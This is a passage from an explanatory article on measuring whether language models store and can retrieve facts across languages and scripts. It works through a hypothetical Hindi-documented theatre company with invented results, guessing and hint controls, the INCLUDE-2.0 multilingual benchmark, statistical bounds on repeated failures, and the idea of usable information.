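Each method described so far removes one obstacle to answering a question, such as an unfamiliar spelling or a ban on thinking. A tester can narrow down where retrieval fails by applying the methods in order to a single fact.

In a hypothetical example, the only article about Neelkanth, a small theatre company in central India, is in Hindi and says that Kamla Dubey founded it. When asked in Hebrew who founded Neelkanth, a model usually names someone else. This case is harder than Kreeda Bharti's founding year because the model must also write the founder's name in Hebrew letters.

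The tester collects 100 answers for each test. To measure guessing, the tester also writes a similar article about a company that doesn't exist, picks a founder's name in advance, and runs the same tests on that article. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100, using invented results.

| Test | Neelkanth | Non-existent company |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in Hindi | 92 | 1 |
| Complete the Hindi article from just before the founder's name | 98 | 2 |
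| Ask in Hebrew, counting only answers in Hebrew | 9 | 1 |
| Count the same answers in any language or script | 13 | 1 |
| Ask in Hebrew, with the company's name in Devanagari | 64 | 1 |
| Ask in Hebrew, with thinking in Hebrew | 41 | 1 |
| Ask in Hebrew, with thinking in Hindi and the same token limit | 70 | 2 |

The Hindi answers show that the model has stored the fact, so completing the article adds little here. It would have mattered if the model had failed the Hindi question, because it could then have revealed a stored fact that the model cannot recall in any language.

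In Hebrew, only four of the 91 answers first marked wrong were correct but written in another script, so script conversion is a small part of the problem. Thirteen correct answers would lose a vote if the model named some famous director 20 times, but 13 is still far more than guessing produced. Using the Devanagari name closes about two thirds of the remaining gap with the Hindi result. When the model thinks in Hebrew, it recovers many answers without help from the tester, so a route from the Hebrew question to those facts exists but uses extra tokens.

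Most likely, the model often fails to recognise the company's name in Hebrew letters, but the fact could still be stored only in Hindi. The Devanagari name and the Hindi thinking both lead the model back to Hindi, so they would help just as much if it were. A model that stores the fact only in Hindi and sometimes translates the question internally can give the same answers as a model with a shared store and an unreliable route to it. To tell these two models apart, researchers would need evidence from inside the model or from its training, for instance by removing facts from the training text of one language.

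### What each pattern favours

Other results would suggest different conclusions. The next table lists the main patterns of results for a fact documented only in Hindi, and the rival explanations that each pattern does not rule out.

| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Rivals that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Every test fails | The fact is absent | An untried route; a faulty question or answer key |
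| The model completes the article but fails the question in both languages | Poor recall in every language | The article's text gives the answer away |
| Hindi works; Hebrew fails even with the original name and thinking | Storage tied to Hindi | A shared store with a failure after recognition; too few attempts |
| Hindi works; Hebrew attempts succeed more often than guessing would | An unreliable route | A weak second copy learned from other text |
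| Hebrew attempts give the right answer in another script | Failed conversion | A reference list that omits valid Hebrew spellings |
| The name in Devanagari restores the answer | Failed recognition | A Hindi-only store; a badly translated question |
| Thinking works; filler of equal length does not | Recall through related facts | Inference from other facts; better guesses |
| Thinking in Hindi beats thinking in Hebrew at equal cost | An easier route through Hindi | A Hindi-only store; better reasoning in Hindi generally |

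Several patterns can occur together, as they do for Neelkanth. The tester should also fix the order of the tests, the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, a tester who keeps adding tests until one succeeds will eventually count a lucky guess as a recovered fact.

### Controls

The non-existent company matters because a plausible guess can look like a remembered fact. Events that happened after a model's training ended, like those in *LiveCLKTBench*, would serve the same purpose. An event's date is better evidence that the model lacks the fact than a wrong answer is, because a wrong answer could also be a failure of recall.

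If the tester offers a choice of answers, the wrong ones should be hard to eliminate. For Neelkanth, that means other founders of theatre companies in the same region. Xia and colleagues measured this effect using English words that models had failed to name. With the original options, models recognised 11.2 words for every one they did not. When the wrong options were chosen for their similar definitions, the ratio fell to 5.7 to 1.

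A test that gives models hints also needs equally plausible wrong hints for comparison. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave each model the correct answer's first token and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. It also raised accuracy in all seven languages of a second test. But a first token can greatly narrow the choice. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, the first token of 1992 is "199", which leaves ten possible years.

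Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They tested each question twice, starting the model's answer with the first token of the correct answer and then with the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had considered the two starts about equally likely. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer 74 per cent of the time after the correct start and 78 per cent after the wrong one, so a changed answer does little to distinguish a correct start from a wrong one. Its continuation was more confident after the correct start in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For three other models, the figure was 60 to 65 per cent.

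This is evidence that the models have some information about the correct answers, though not necessarily the whole fact. The models might also be more confident when the start of an answer suits the country in the question. But the preference remained after a finer matching of answer types in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which this was tried.

Comparisons of thinking need equal token limits and similar instructions, because even a neutral opening can raise accuracy. Bandarkar and colleagues found that a control opening without the original name raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on cross-script questions from 18.5 to 19.3 per cent, and adding the name raised it to 20.7. Without the control, more than a third of the total gain would have been mistaken for better recognition. Hebrew and Hindi use different numbers of tokens for the same content, so the tester should also repeat the comparison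 with limits that allow about the same amount of text.

Lastly, grading must be equally strict in each language. The name Kamla Dubey has several reasonable Hebrew spellings, so the tester should list them before seeing any answers. An automatic grader doesn't remove the problem, because Piratla and colleagues found that theirs made slightly more mistakes outside English.

### INCLUDE-2.0

Romanou and colleagues ran a much simpler version of this comparison on a far larger scale. Their benchmark, INCLUDE-2.0, has over 220,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly taken from school, university and professional exams. They used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English so they could compare a model's answers to the original and the translation.

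GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four groups. The first contains questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics. The second contains questions whose answers vary by country, such as what the speed limit is. The third covers fixed facts about a region that are documented worldwide, such as a major war, and the fourth covers those documented mainly in local sources, such as a traditional instrument. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched human annotators' labels about 80 per cent of the time.

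For each question, a model can answer correctly in both languages, only in English, only in the original language, or in neither. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models did no better than chance in either language. Of the questions about fixed regional facts, 13.6 per cent were knowledge-dark, but the share varied widely between countries. The table divides the knowledge-dark questions into those near chance and those significantly below it, as percentages of each country's questions.

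| Country | Questions | Dark | Near chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 259 | 37.5 | 4.6 | 32.8 |
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 6.3 |

Romanou and colleagues think the models most likely lack these facts. That is probably true of many of the facts, given how little Ghanaian and Nigerian material is on the web. But models that know nothing and guess evenly should be right about 25 per cent of the time. To score below that, they must favour the same wrong option. An attractive but false option, a mistranslation or an error in the answer key could cause this. Models score below chance on about half of Ghana's dark questions and nearly nine tenths of Qatar's, so ignorance alone does not explain the results.

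Models may also fail in the two languages for related reasons. In Tangale, a Nigerian language, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered only 25.3 per cent of questions correctly, although it had the best average across languages. If models can barely read a language, failure in it is almost no evidence of what they have stored. The test then depends on the English version, which GPT-5.5 may have mistranslated. In Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia, Gemini scored 23.3 per cent, and the ranking of the models was unrelated to their overall ranking. A faulty answer key would have the same effect.

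Pooling models can also hide knowledge. If one model always answers a question correctly and the other 22 guess, the group's expected score is 28 per cent, barely above chance. Most of the 23 are open models, and several are small. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain because, as Romanou and colleagues warn, the exams differ in subject and difficulty.

### Questions answered in only one language

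On the three groups of questions that involve a region, all four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. The exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

Many questions that a model gets right in only one language are lucky guesses. A model that guesses blindly and independently in each language will be right only in English on 18.75 per cent of questions and only in the original language on another 18.75 per cent. Because such guessing produces equal shares, the useful evidence is the difference between them. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right only in the original language on 13.6 per cent of regional questions and only in English on 3.8 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B was right only in the original language on 13.0 per cent and only in English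 on 24.0 per cent.

Translation errors could explain some of the frontier models' advantage in the original languages. Questions whose answers are the same everywhere offer a check, because local knowledge should not matter for them. The table gives accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points.

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Varies by country | Documented worldwide | Documented locally |
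|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +8.2 | +1.1 | +6.2 |

The advantage for regional facts documented worldwide is within a point of the advantage for universal questions. For facts documented locally, it is 5 to 8 points larger. This may be because frontier models recall such facts more easily in the language of the sources, or because the name of a local dish or ritual loses more in translation than a physics problem does. Asking the question in English but keeping the local term in its original spelling would help to separate the two explanations.

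The open models seem to do worse in the original languages mostly because they have trouble reading those languages in general. Of the regional questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5 per cent in the original language. For questions whose answers are the same everywhere, the figure was 54.2 per cent. No model had a gap of more than 5.8 points between the two rates. Few of the failures therefore seem to come from a special difficulty in retrieving regional facts.

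### Why failure cannot prove absence

A correct answer shows that the model had the information, unless it guessed or inferred the answer. Models can sometimes infer even obscure facts. For example, if Neelkanth's full name were the Kamla Dubey Theatre, a model could name the founder without having stored anything about her. Calderon and colleagues call this "inference without encoding".

Failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the routes the tester tried did not work. Repetition can limit how often a particular route succeeds. If the model fails n times in a row, and the attempts are independent, the highest success rate still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence is:

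- highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every attempt fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's success rate is about 14 per cent after 20 attempts, 3 per cent after 100 and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. Xia and colleagues note that a word a model names in 10 per cent of attempts has a 12 per cent chance of never appearing in their 20 samples.

The limit applies only to one question with one set of settings. A thousand failures in Hebrew don't establish whether the model would fail in Hindi, or on the same Hebrew question with thinking turned on. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used in *Inside-Out* picked out some correct answers that the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts. Testing more routes reduces the chance of missing a stored fact, but no study can test every possible prompt, hint and internal intervention.

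Knowing what was in the training text gives much stronger evidence that a fact is missing from the model. If no document mentions Kamla Dubey or Neelkanth, the model had nothing to learn the connection from. If documents do mention them, the model may still fail because it never learned the fact or because later training erased it.

### Available at what cost

Information theory has a similar problem. An encrypted message may fully determine an opponent's plans, yet be useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, a 2020 paper, deals with this by limiting the methods that a reader may use:

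- usable information = uncertainty about the answer without the message − uncertainty with it, using the best permitted method in each case

If every method is allowed, this becomes the ordinary measure of information, which ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to the internal states of neural networks. A state may contain a lot of information in a form so complicated that a simple method can use very little of it. A probe that computes a weighted sum might therefore find nothing about Neelkanth's founder where a more complex probe would succeed.

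Likewise, calling a model's fact "stored but inaccessible" has no clear meaning until someone states how much computation the model may use and what help it may get. Without those limits, every fact would count as accessible, because a prompt containing Kamla Dubey's name always produces the answer, and endless guessing eventually does too.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a fact as accessible if at least one of a fixed set of prompts produces the correct answer without a hint. The set includes 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five randomness settings. Using a fixed set makes results comparable, but requiring only one success is lenient because, with so many attempts, the model may guess correctly by luck. It would be safer to require a success rate clearly above the rate for facts the model is known to lack.

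For Neelkanth, the tester could report that without thinking, the model names the founder in 92 per cent of Hindi attempts and 13 per cent of Hebrew attempts, and that with a stated number of Hindi thinking tokens, it does so in 70 per cent of Hebrew attempts. A user who needs an immediate answer in Hebrew could reasonably call the fact inaccessible, while a developer who can wait for the thinking could call it accessible. If the model needed a million tokens, the fact would be effectively missing for almost every user, but a developer might still be able to make it easier to recall through further training.
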